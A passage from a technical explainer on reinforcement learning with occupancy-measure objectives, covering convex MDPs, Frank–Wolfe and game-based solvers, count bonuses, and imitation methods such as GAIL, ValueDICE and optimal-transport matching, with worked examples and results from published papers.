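average payoff ≥ max over λ of L(d̄,λ) − δ_K = f(d̄) − δ_K.

Putting the two together,

f(d̄) ≤ best possible f + ε_K + δ_K.

Any pair of algorithms with shrinking regret will therefore solve the problem. Standard choices have regrets proportional to 1/√K after K rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the error bound. The Frank–Wolfe method is the pair in which the cost player uses the gradient at the average occupancy and the policy player solves each problem completely. Learning rewards from an expert's recordings also fits the scheme, where f is a divergence from the expert.

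The error shrinks much faster in some variants of Frank–Wolfe. One recalculates the weights of all the policies found so far instead of fixing them in advance. In the fork example, it would stop as soon as it had found "always A" and "always B", because mixing those two policies with the right weights can produce any split.

A policy player doesn't need to solve each problem completely either. Zahavy and colleagues prove that UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable environment consistent with its data, keeps its regret low even when the reward changes every round. The amount of data needed then grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ when the policy player solves every problem to increasing accuracy.

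These figures assume that the cost player knows the true occupancy of every policy, but in practice it has to be estimated from data. Zahavy and colleagues say that collecting fresh data for every policy raises the total back to 1/ε³. They conjecture that reusing old data to learn the environment's transition probabilities, and then calculating the occupancies from those, would restore 1/ε². *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* reports that Moreno and colleagues reached that rate in 2025 for environments with small, finite sets of states and actions.

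When f isn't convex, the game no longer finds the best policy, but f(d̄) is still an upper bound on the best possible value and L(d̄,λ̄) a lower bound, as long as the players have reached an equilibrium. If the two bounds are close, the policy is nearly optimal.

### Two meanings of "reward is enough"

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al.) proves that no fixed reward is enough for convex MDPs, but that any algorithm that solves ordinary reward problems can solve a convex one by working through a sequence of them. For example, a robotics team that wants even coverage can keep its existing training code and change only the reward between rounds.

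The team can't save one of those rewards and give it to somebody else to reproduce the even split. A new agent trained on the first reward in the table above would always go to B, and one trained on the second could do anything. The information about the even split is in the objective and in the rule that turns the mixture's visits into the next reward.

This makes the title a much weaker claim than the hypothesis that rewards can express every goal. It is still useful, because it means that coverage and imitation don't need a separate kind of learning algorithm, despite the case against fixed rewards.

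### Count bonuses as gradients

Designers of exploration bonuses were using moving rewards of this kind before anyone described them as gradients. The count bonus 1/√N(s) is the derivative of 2√N(s), so the bonuses for all states together are the gradient of

2 × the sum over s of √N(s).

The square root is concave, so going from 1 visit to 4 adds 2 to the total, as does going from 100 to 121. The total is therefore largest when the visits are spread evenly, provided the environment allows it.

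The count bonuses along a run add up to roughly the coverage score. An agent that visits A 100 times collects 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 = 18.6, close to 2√100 = 20. With 90 visits to A and 10 to B it collects 22.6, and with 50 to each it collects 25.5. The count bonus is a moving reward unless the state includes the visit counts.

Maximising a count bonus is a different objective from maximising entropy, though both favour even visits. When a state's visits quadruple, its count bonus halves. A state's entropy reward falls by log 4, about 1.39, when its share of visits quadruples.

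The square root also explains how the bonus fades when there is a task reward r. Let n be the total number of visits and d(s) = N(s)/n. Then r + c/√N(s) is the gradient of

return + (2c/√n) × the sum over s of √d(s).

The weight on coverage falls as 1/√n, so after 10,000 visits it is a tenth of what it was after 100. Choosing c sets the weight at every visit count, whether or not the task needs that schedule.

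The resemblance to Frank–Wolfe isn't exact. Frank–Wolfe keeps the reward fixed until an algorithm has solved the problem, while a count bonus changes at every visit and the policy changes only a little in between. Using a count bonus is closer to the version of the game in which the policy player makes one update per round. The point about averages still applies. The accumulated visits are evenly spread, but those of the last policy may not be, so the method is more useful for collecting data than for producing a final policy.

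### Policy gradients for general objectives

A mixture of thousands of neural networks is awkward to store. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* that in a small environment the occupancies can be averaged and converted back into one memoryless policy. But this requires knowing how often each network visits each state. An alternative is to adjust a single policy directly.

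The chain rule shows how. A small change in the policy changes the occupancy a little, and the objective F changes by

the sum over (s,a) of (gradient of F at d)(s,a) × (change in d(s,a)).

This equals the change in ordinary return if the gradient were a fixed reward. So the algorithm computes the gradient at the current policy's occupancy, uses it as a fixed reward for one policy-gradient step, and then recomputes it.

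In the fork, the slope of state entropy with respect to p is 0.9 log((1−p)/p). Gradient ascent from p = 0.9 with a step size of 0.1 moves p to 0.70, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.55, and then closer to 0.5. The policy does not jump between "always A" and "always B", and the final policy is itself the solution.

Geist and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this search reaches the global optimum in small environments, even though entropy isn't concave in the policy and the search might therefore have stopped at a local optimum. The agent can achieve every occupancy on the straight line from its current occupancy to the best one, and each of these corresponds to a policy. Because the objective is concave in the occupancy, its values along that line are at least as high as a straight line drawn between its two end values. If nearby occupancies also correspond to nearby policies,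 there is always a better policy close to the current one, unless the current one is already optimal.

Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, show why that last condition matters with a toy problem, minimising −x² for x between 0 and 1. Written in terms of u = x², the objective is −u, which is linear. But the slope of −x² is zero at x = 0, so a gradient method that starts there stays there, even though it is the worst point. Small changes in x near zero produce much smaller changes in u. Similarly, in an MDP with rarely visited states, large changes to the policy in those states barely affect the occupancy.

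They exclude this by requiring two transformed points to be at least μ times as far apart as the original points. Their gradient method then gets within ε of the optimum using a number of noisy gradient estimates proportional to 1/(μ⁴ε³), if noise is the limiting factor. When μ is ten times smaller, the bound is ten thousand times larger. A problem with no false peaks can still be hard to solve. They cite one with a hidden convex form on which every method that only moves downhill, when started from one particular point, takes a number of iterations exponential in the dimension to lower the value by 75%.

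Their result also assumes that gradient estimates are correct on average. This is difficult to achieve with occupancy objectives, because the reward depends nonlinearly on estimated visits. If an agent goes to B in 10% of its runs, a sample of ten runs misses B 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy reward for B is then infinite. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by expressing each gradient as the solution of its own small two-player game.

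### A crowd of agents

Geist and colleagues connect occupancy objectives to mean-field games, which model a very large number of identical agents. Each agent's reward depends on what the crowd does, but no single agent noticeably affects the crowd. The crowd is in equilibrium when no agent can gain by behaving differently. Geist and colleagues prove that if the reward is the gradient of a concave objective, the crowd is in equilibrium exactly when its occupancy is optimal for that objective.

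Under a state-entropy objective, the reward in a room falls as more agents go there. When 70% of them go to A, the rewards are −0.54 in A and 0.31 in B, so any agent would do better in B. When they split evenly, the rewards are equal and no agent has a reason to move. This even split can be stable because, if more agents start going to A, the reward there drops below the reward in B, which gives them a reason to move back. A fixed reward doesn't depend on how the agents split, so it can't correct such a shift.

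It also gives a practical stopping rule. The highest achievable entropy in a new environment is usually unknown, so a designer can't tell from a score of 0.875 how much room for improvement is left. The designer can instead compute how much one agent could gain by deviating. This gain is zero at the optimum and, when the objective is concave, never smaller than the remaining gap. It can overstate the gap, though. At the 70–30 split the gain is 0.53 nats and the true gap is 0.07. Computing the gain requires solving one extra reinforcement learning problem to find the best deviation.

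In this setting the Frank–Wolfe method is fictitious play, an old procedure in which each player responds to the average of what the others have done so far. This equivalence gives a convergence rate for both. If the objective is smooth and the weights shrink steadily, the gap after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T, which is better than the 1/√K rate for general pairs of players.

Geist and colleagues also borrowed online mirror descent, a faster method, from mean-field games. It evaluates the current policy under the current reward, adds the resulting action values to a running total, and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total. It never has to solve a complete problem. They compared it with fictitious play on a small four-room grid, limiting a single pass of fictitious play to 300 iterations and using roughly equal numbers of policy evaluations.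 Mirror descent improved much faster on all four tasks, including coverage and matching a target distribution. The final entropies were almost identical, though the visits looked more even under mirror descent. The environment was tiny and its dynamics were known exactly, so the comparison did not involve estimating visits.

### Estimating visits in large spaces

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs only the rewards along the agent's path, but an algorithm for occupancy objectives also needs the fraction of visits that go to each state on that path. This fraction is hard to estimate in a large space, where the agent may never see the same state twice. Most of the theory therefore covers only small environments.

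*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) removes the dependence on the number of states by assuming that the environment has a compact description. Each state-action pair has a known list of features φ(s,a), each next state has a known list ψ(s′), and the transition probability is

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where the agent has to learn only the matrix M. With 20 features of each kind, M has 400 entries, however many states there are. The visits then take a compact form too. The probability of being in state s and taking action a at some step is the policy's probability for that action times ωᵀMψ(s), where ω is the average of the features φ at the previous step. The agent can estimate ω from sampled runs without counting visits to individual states.

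The algorithm combines this with a policy gradient and a bonus for poorly known features. If it collects new runs for every policy, the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴. Estimating ω from earlier policies' runs reduces this to 1/ε², plus an error from keeping the policies within a manageable family. The same rate holds in a more general model where only φ is known. In each case the dependence on ε matches ordinary reinforcement learning under similar assumptions, so optimising a concave objective need not require a worse rate.

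The guarantees depend heavily on having the right features, and finding them for camera images is itself a research problem. Smoothing the entropy also brings back some of the dependence on the number of states. The method adds a constant τ inside the logarithm, and the number of runs in the 1/ε² bound can grow as 1/τ². With a million equally visited states, each has a share of 0.000001. If τ is 0.01, an unvisited state's reward is only about 0.0001 higher than a visited one's, so the objective hardly encourages coverage. A τ small enough to make the two rewards clearly different would make the bound extremely large.

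### Training before the objective is known

All these methods must start over when the objective changes. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation before the objective is known. They build on forward-backward representations, which learn a family of policies from recorded data without any reward. A vector z selects a policy. Two networks, one for where a policy starts and one for where it ends up, predict each policy's visits. Given a new reward, the method calculates the right z directly, with no further training.

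For occupancy objectives, the original method's family of policies may again lack an optimal policy. For example, in an environment with one state and two actions, maximising entropy over the actions requires choosing each action half the time. But the family may contain only the two policies that always choose the same action, which are enough to optimise any ordinary reward.

The soft version trains each policy with a bonus for random actions. In the fork, such a bonus allowed a fixed reward to make a 70–30 split uniquely optimal, but the designer had to know the split to calculate the reward. Bagatella and colleagues instead search over vectors z. They predict the visits of each vector's policy, score those visits with the objective and keep the policy with the best score. They rescale z so that the search covers a bounded ball, with the uniformly random policy at the centre and nearly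 deterministic ones near the surface. The result is one memoryless policy rather than a mixture.

They prove that if the networks are exact, the family contains a policy within any chosen distance of the optimum for every differentiable objective, convex or not. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search will find that policy, or that real networks come close enough to being exact. The predicted visits are also relative to the recorded data, so a state missing from the recordings has a predicted share of zero under every policy. This may be acceptable for imitation that stays within the recorded states, but it limits pure exploration to places that some earlier agent has already reached.

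### When the objective itself may be wrong

A designer may also be unsure which objective to use. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximise its score on whichever objective in a chosen set it does worst on. If one objective rewards staying in A and the other rewards staying in B, this is the earlier goal of maximising the lower of two returns, and the best policy at the fork splits evenly between A and B. Each objective is an ordinary reward, but taking the worst of them produces a concave occupancy objective. Zahavy and colleagues work in the other direction in their game, starting with a convex objective and writing it as a worst case over costs.

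Liu and colleagues alternate between making the objective worse and improving the policy. Their main theorem requires the objective to be strongly concave in the uncertain quantity, and the fork example meets this condition only with an extra penalty term. The theorem then guarantees convergence at a rate of 1/√K, but only to a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. In small environments with known dynamics, they can optimise the occupancy directly and prove that the result is the global optimum. For larger problems, they estimate the visits and gradients by sampling runs. They also assume that the objective's gradient is bounded, so entropy again needs smoothing before the theorem applies.

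## How imitation by occupancy matching works

When the objective is the distance from an expert, the changing reward comes from comparing the learner's visits with the expert's recorded ones. Early methods compared a few averages that the designer picked. Later methods train a neural network to compare the whole occupancy.

### Apprenticeship learning

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed apprenticeship learning. The designer lists features of each step, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane or too close to the car in front. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), but their method doesn't require knowing the weights w.

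The return is then

the sum over (s,a) of d(s,a) w·φ(s,a) = w·μ, where μ = the sum over (s,a) of d(s,a) φ(s,a).

The vector μ contains the average of each feature over the policy's visits. Let μ_E be the same vector for the expert. The difference in return is w·(μ − μ_E), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

|return of learner − return of expert| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖.

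If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's feature averages are within ε of the expert's, the learner's return is also within ε of the expert's. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) concludes that the learner can match the averages without working out the true reward.

Suppose the expert driver spends 80% of the time in the right-hand lane and 5% too close to another car, while the learner spends 77% and 9%. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the Euclidean distance is 0.05. Under any reward with weights of length 1 or less, the two drivers' average rewards differ by at most 0.05. The difference reaches 0.05 when the weights are 0.6 for the right-hand lane and −0.8 for following too closely.

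Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the reward weights that best separate the expert from the policies found so far, trains a policy on that reward, and adds it to a mixture. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) shows that their "projection algorithm" is a Frank–Wolfe method on the feature averages.

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used a different set of weights, which *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes as non-negative and summing to 1. If each feature measures something bad, the learner minimises its largest excess over the expert on any single feature, which lets it surpass the expert. For example, a learner that follows too closely 3% of the time and leaves the road 1% of the time does better than an expert with rates of 5% and 2%, under any of these weights. Feature matching would instead move the learner's rates back towards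 the expert's.

Both methods minimise the learner's worst-case loss over a class of possible rewards. Viano and colleagues show how the class determines which distance between occupancies is minimised. If the class contains every cost between −1 and 1, the worst case is the sum of |d − e|, known as total variation (some authors halve it). If it contains the costs that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the worst case is the Wasserstein distance.

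A small class gives a weak guarantee. If the fork's only feature is whether the agent has left START, every policy matches the expert. At the other extreme, with one feature for each state-action pair, μ is the occupancy measure itself.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as matching

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the expert's reward or cost from recordings. The version they used looks for a cost c that makes the expert look as good as possible compared with the best alternative policy:

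max over c of [ min over policies of (expected cost − H) ] − expert's expected cost,

where H is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, averaged over its visits. A designer would then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered cost, with the same entropy bonus.

Ho and Ermon proved that these two stages together amount to occupancy matching. The argument is short if c can be any function.

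1. The expected costs are linear in the occupancies, so the expression equals −H plus the sum over (s,a) of c(s,a)(d(s,a) − e(s,a)).
2. The expression is convex in d and linear in c, so the order of "min" and "max" doesn't matter.
3. With the maximum taken first, any pair where d differs from e lets c make the expression as large as it likes. The only occupancy with a finite score is d = e.

The costs act as Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that enforce a constraint. One such multiplier is the reward of 0.094 for each step in A, which made the fork's 70–30 split the only optimal one under an entropy bonus.

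Exact matching is a bad idea with a finite set of recordings, because in a large environment most pairs never appear in them and the learner would have to avoid every such pair. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the cost function, which replaces the strict constraint with a distance between d and e. One penalty restricts the costs to weighted sums of features and recovers apprenticeship learning. Another, which they designed, allows any cost function with negative values and adapts to the recordings, leading to a method that works with neural networks.

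### The discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a discriminator on state-action pairs from the recordings and from the learner. Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round.) Training repeats three steps:

1. run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs;
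2. adjust the discriminator to separate them from the expert's pairs;
3. adjust the policy slightly, using a reward that is higher where D is higher.

This is a case of the general game between a policy and a cost. Because the reward estimates are noisy, the policy step uses TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

With equal numbers of pairs from each side, the best possible discriminator is

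D = e / (e + d).

SQIL's constant rewards average out to the same expression. Rearranging it gives the density ratio:

log D − log(1 − D) = log(e/d).

So a network trained only to classify pairs also estimates how much more often the expert visits each pair than the learner does, without estimating either occupancy separately.

In the fork with p = 0.5, the expert's share of A is 0.63 and the learner's is 0.45. The log-ratio reward is log(0.63/0.45) = 0.336 in A and log(0.27/0.45) = −0.511 in B. The two moves out of START have these same two rewards.

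| Learner's p | Reward at A | Reward at B | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 | towards A |
| 0.6 | 0.154 | −0.288 | towards A |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.8 | −0.134 | 0.405 | towards B |

If the designer froze the reward from the first row, the return would rise linearly in p with a slope of 0.847, and the agent would end up always going to A. If the designer instead re-estimates the reward after each small step, the reward disappears at p = 0.7. GAIL therefore never recovers the expert's reward function, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count it as inverse reinforcement learning.

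The discriminator's best achievable score also measures the mismatch. Up to a constant, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL(d‖m) + KL(e‖m), where m = (d + e)/2.

An ideal discriminator is right 60% of the time at p = 0.5 and does no better than chance at p = 0.7. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still presents GAIL as a Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancies minus a weighted entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero in all but one of their tasks.

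### What the first experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts on the true rewards, kept about 50 state-action pairs from each recorded run, and hid the rewards from the learners. One of the two apprenticeship baselines used Abbeel and Ng's class of costs, and the other used Syed and Schapire's. Both baselines had the same networks and the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL.

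| Task and number of recordings | Random policy | Abbeel–Ng class | Syed–Schapire class | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions. Their guarantee covers only rewards inside the chosen class, and the true reward was apparently outside it. GAIL also did worse than random actions on Reacher, a simple arm, when it had four recordings. It scored −67, compared with −43 for random actions and −4 for the expert.

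GAIL needs few recordings but a lot of practice. The Hopper runs used 25 million simulator steps and the Humanoid runs used 75 million, which Ho and Ermon say is comparable to what it took to train the experts with the true reward. That much practice is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot.

### When the learner can't match the expert

If the learner can copy the expert's occupancy exactly, doing so minimizes every reasonable divergence. The choice of divergence matters when the learner can't, for example because its network can only output one steering angle plus some noise.

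Suppose a path splits around a tree. The expert goes left 49% of the time, hits the tree 2% of the time, and goes right 49% of the time. The learner can choose between only two policies. The first goes left 96% of the time, hits the tree 3% of the time, and goes right 1% of the time. The second goes left 25% of the time, hits the tree 50% of the time, and goes right 25% of the time.

| Measure of mismatch | Commit | Hedge | Better policy |
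|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(d‖e) | 0.62 | 1.27 | commit |
| Forward KL, KL(e‖d) | 1.57 | 0.60 | hedge |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.376 | 0.355 | hedge, narrowly |
| Wasserstein, tree 1 unit from each side | 0.95 | 0.48 | hedge |

Reverse KL averages over the learner's visits, so it severely penalises a learner that often goes where the expert rarely does. Forward KL averages over the expert's visits, so it penalises a learner that leaves out some of what the expert does. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is one of the expert's typical ways of behaving.

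Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that copying any one of the expert's modes is enough for many tasks, so they recommend reverse KL. They report that GAIL often settles between modes, which in this example means hitting the tree. Their argument works if the goal is only to get past the tree, but not if it is to simulate traffic realistically, since half the drivers should then go right.

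Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared the two directions on four simulated robots. They show that AIRL, an adversarial method from 2018 that uses the log-ratio reward, minimises reverse KL. For forward KL they kept the same discriminator and changed the reward to

−(e/d) × log(e/d),

calling the result FAIRL. With 32 recordings, FAIRL scored 6,365 on Ant against AIRL's 5,984, and 4,807 on Walker against 4,433. On the other two robots the scores were almost equal. The averages come from three training runs each, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that more tuning could put either method ahead. They leave the question of mode-seeking open, since settling it would need experts who behave in several distinct ways.

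The FAIRL reward also behaves strangely in the fork. At p = 0.5 it is −0.47 in A and +0.31 in B, which sends the learner away from the expert. The paper proves that the reward's average over the learner's visits equals −KL(e‖d). But the reward changes whenever the policy does, so an update that treats it as fixed leaves out part of the gradient. The full gradient of −KL(e‖d) is e/d, which is 1.4 in A and 0.6 in B and moves the learner toward the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the reward is highest where the expert goes slightly less often than the learner, which they interpret as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside in. FAIRL's good scores show that it can work, but the proof doesn't explain why.

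### What a small divergence guarantees

Most of these measures also limit how much return the learner loses when it gets close to the expert. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) explains the link through total variation. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the learner's loss is at most half the sum of |d − e|. By Pinsker's inequality that sum is at most √(2 KL), so the loss is at most √(KL/2). In the fork at p = 0.5, KL(d‖e) is 0.087 over state-action pairs, which gives a limit of 0.209, compared with a true worst case of 0.2.

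Unlike the guarantee for feature matching, this one covers every bounded reward on state-action pairs, but it is useful only when the divergence is small. Early in training, the learner may never visit a state that the expert visits, and the bound is then uninformative.

### Learning from old data

GAIL needs so much interaction with the environment mainly because its discriminator requires fresh data from the current policy at every update. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) instead trains the discriminator on a replay buffer, which stores everything the learner has done so far. This reduced the amount of interaction by a factor of about ten on average.

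But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old policies. In the fork, half the buffer could come from "always A" and half from the current policy, which goes to A 40% of the time. The buffer average is 70%, the same as the expert's, so the discriminator finds no difference and the reward gives the learner no reason to change. Weighting the old data would correct this in principle. The paper omits the weights because they are hard to estimate and reports that the method works well without them.

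Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, found a way to write KL(d‖e) without any samples from the learner's occupancy. Their method, ValueDICE, begins with an identity by Donsker and Varadhan:

−KL(d‖e) = min over x of log E_e[exp(x)] − E_d[x],

where x can be any function of the state and action, and E_e and E_d are averages over the expert's and the learner's visits. The best x is log(d/e), up to a constant. The second average is the inconvenient one, because it needs the learner's visits. ValueDICE replaces x by a difference:

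x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ × the expected value of ν at the learner's next state and action.

When this is averaged over the learner's visits, the ν of every visit after time 0 appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign from the step before. Only the visits at time 0 are left:

E_d[x] = (1−γ) × the expected value of ν at the start.

The objective now needs only the expert's recorded steps, some starting states, and the actions that the learner would choose in them.

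The identity holds in the fork example. At p = 0.5, the best x is −0.336 on the way to A and in A, and 0.511 for B. Summing these values over an infinite run with γ = 0.9 multiplies them by ten, so ν at the start is −3.36 for going to A and 5.11 for going to B. The first term of the identity is log 1 = 0, and the average of the two ν values, multiplied by 0.1, is 0.087, which is the KL divergence.

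The function ν is a value function for the log-ratio cost. The learner can use ν to determine that going to A leads to a lower total cost and improve its policy directly, without a separate reward or reinforcement learning algorithm.

In one test, states formed a ring and the recordings of the expert covered only three of them. ValueDICE learned to return to the expert's states from anywhere on the ring. On simulated robots with a single recording, it matched or outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every task except Walker2d, where it was slightly worse.

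### Problems with ValueDICE

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identify three weaknesses in ValueDICE. First, its objective contains the logarithm of an average, and small batches of data give biased estimates of it. If exp(x) is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the logarithm of the average is 0.693, but single-sample estimates average 0.549. The ValueDICE paper acknowledges this bias and reports that correcting it made little difference.

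A second criticism concerns the replay data that ValueDICE mixes in, usually at 10%, when there are few recordings. Sun and colleagues object that this changes the matching problem, while the ValueDICE paper argues that the expert is still the best policy. Both claims can be true, because adding the same data to the expert's and learner's distributions can change how imperfect learners rank, even though only an exact match still gets a perfect score.

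The change of variables also assumes that the samples follow a true stationary occupancy, which rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested the consequences on HalfCheetah with recordings from experts trained with different algorithms. ValueDICE's performance depended on which expert it imitated, and it sometimes failed to learn at all. Sun and colleagues report that their version, SoftDICE, recovers the expert's behavior from one recording with no further data and outperforms ValueDICE on the standard robot tasks.

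### When nobody recorded the actions

A video of a person walking shows positions but not muscle commands. In such cases, the learner can match the occupancies of states alone. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) does this with a discriminator that takes only states as input.

Matching state occupancy is enough in the fork but not in general because, as Ghasemipour and colleagues point out, two different policies can visit the same states equally often. For example, an agent that walks clockwise round a ring of rooms has the same long-run state occupancy as one that walks anticlockwise. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches pairs of consecutive states instead, which distinguishes the two agents if the ring has at least three rooms. Pairs of states still can't distinguish two actions with the same result, so a learner might copy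 the expert's movements while using far more energy.

Leaving out the actions also makes training harder. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tried various divergences in this setting and ran into numerical instability. Reparameterizing the discriminator's output helped, and their methods then beat the baselines, but only on low-dimensional control tasks.

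If the target distribution leaves out actions, the designer may not need an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions by hand and trained agents to match them. A simulated arm learned to trace a sine curve, and a simulated Fetch robot learned to push a block throughout a chosen part of a table while keeping it inside that area. The second task is a form of exploration. On a harder pushing task, the hand-drawn targets worked much less well than the task's ordinary reward.

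### The sign of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task such as the fork, but it can when episodes can end. This caused problems for adversarial imitation. There are three common ways to turn a discriminator's output into a reward.

| Reward | At A, p = 0.5 | At B, p = 0.5 | Everywhere, p = 0.7 | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.875 | 0.470 | 0.693 | never negative |
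| log D | −0.539 | −0.981 | −0.693 | never positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0 | either |

All three favour A at p = 0.5. But most implementations implicitly set the reward to zero after an episode ends. As a result, an agent with the first reward, used in the original GAIL, gains by prolonging the episode, and an agent with the second gains by ending it early.

Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes to the second state, returns to the first, and then follows the expert's path. An ideal discriminator comparing the two gives D = 0.5 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99 and the reward −log(1 − D), the expert's discounted total is 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The other agent gets 2.44 because it collects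 the reward for the first move twice.

The second reward has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to end the episode. A walking robot that copies the expert perfectly gets −0.693 per step, or about −69 in total over a long run, while one that falls over at once might get a total of only −5. The log-ratio reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents again learn to end the episode.

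These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The agent had no recordings and no learned reward, but it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, because it earned a reward of 0.693 for every step it stayed up. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learner has imitated the expert.

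Their remedy is to count the time after an episode ends. The agent moves to an extra state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. Without this state, the expert's two steps account for about 2% of the discounted time and the other agent's four steps for about 4%, so a constant bonus favours the longer run. With it, both occupancy tables add up to 1, and a constant bonus adds the same amount to every agent's return.

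They tested the remedy on a simulated Kuka arm, using 600 recordings people made in virtual reality. The arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no extra state, but learned quickly with the remedy. So a designer who adopts occupancy matching to avoid writing a reward still has to decide how to convert the discriminator's output into a reward and how to treat the end of an episode.

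### Optimal transport and current practice

More recent work has looked for distances that remain informative when the learner is far from the expert. Suppose the expert stands on square 10 of a corridor. Whether the learner stands on square 5 or square 9, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. It is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so reducing it brings the learner closer to the expert. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, survey work up to April 2026 and give this as the main reason for using it.

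The designer has to specify the distance between any two states. In the earlier example, hedging looked good under the Wasserstein distance because the tree is between left and right. If the designer instead puts the tree 10 units from either side and the two sides 1 unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is 4.8 for hedging and 0.57 for committing, so committing looks better. Zhu and colleagues see this choice as a way to build in knowledge of the task, such as by using walking distance for navigation. They also warn that badly chosen distances can ruin the result, much as a bad tolerance can in motion tracking.

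Imitation methods use optimal transport in two ways. Some estimate the Wasserstein distance with a network trained adversarially, as in GAIL. Others find a way to move the states of a run onto those of a recording with the least total movement, and give each step a lower reward the farther its state has to move. If a run visits positions 0, 1 and 2 and the recording visits 0, 2 and 4, the three steps move by 0, 1 and 2, so the last one gets the lowest reward. The second approach needs no discriminator and can add rewards to data that has already been collected.

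The second approach ignores the order of the states unless the designer builds it in, so a run that visits 2, 1 and 0 has the same total. It also scores runs separately, so it has the same problem with mixed experts. With rooms one unit apart, a run to A is at distance 0.27 from the fork expert's average visits and a run to B is at distance 0.63, so "always A" wins. If the method instead compares each run with the most similar recording, every run is at distance zero and any p is optimal, so neither version singles out the 70–30 split.

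Zhu and colleagues list transport between long runs as an open problem because it requires a lot of computation. Their survey concentrates on how the methods work and mostly leaves out performance comparisons, since those depend heavily on the task and experimental setup. It therefore doesn't establish that transport beats a well-tuned discriminator.

The strongest humanoid robotics results described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, came from motion tracking with hand-written error terms, not from occupancy matching. The 2026 work on simulated muscles falls between the two approaches, because a discriminator evaluates the tracking errors but the recording still specifies what the body should do at each moment.

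## Whether occupancy matching beats copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL needs a lot. Cloning trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. In the fork, if seven of ten recordings go to A, a cloned policy and a policy that matches the recorded visits both go to A 70% of the time. The case for matching depends on longer tasks, where one mistake changes the states the agent sees afterwards.

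### How errors compound

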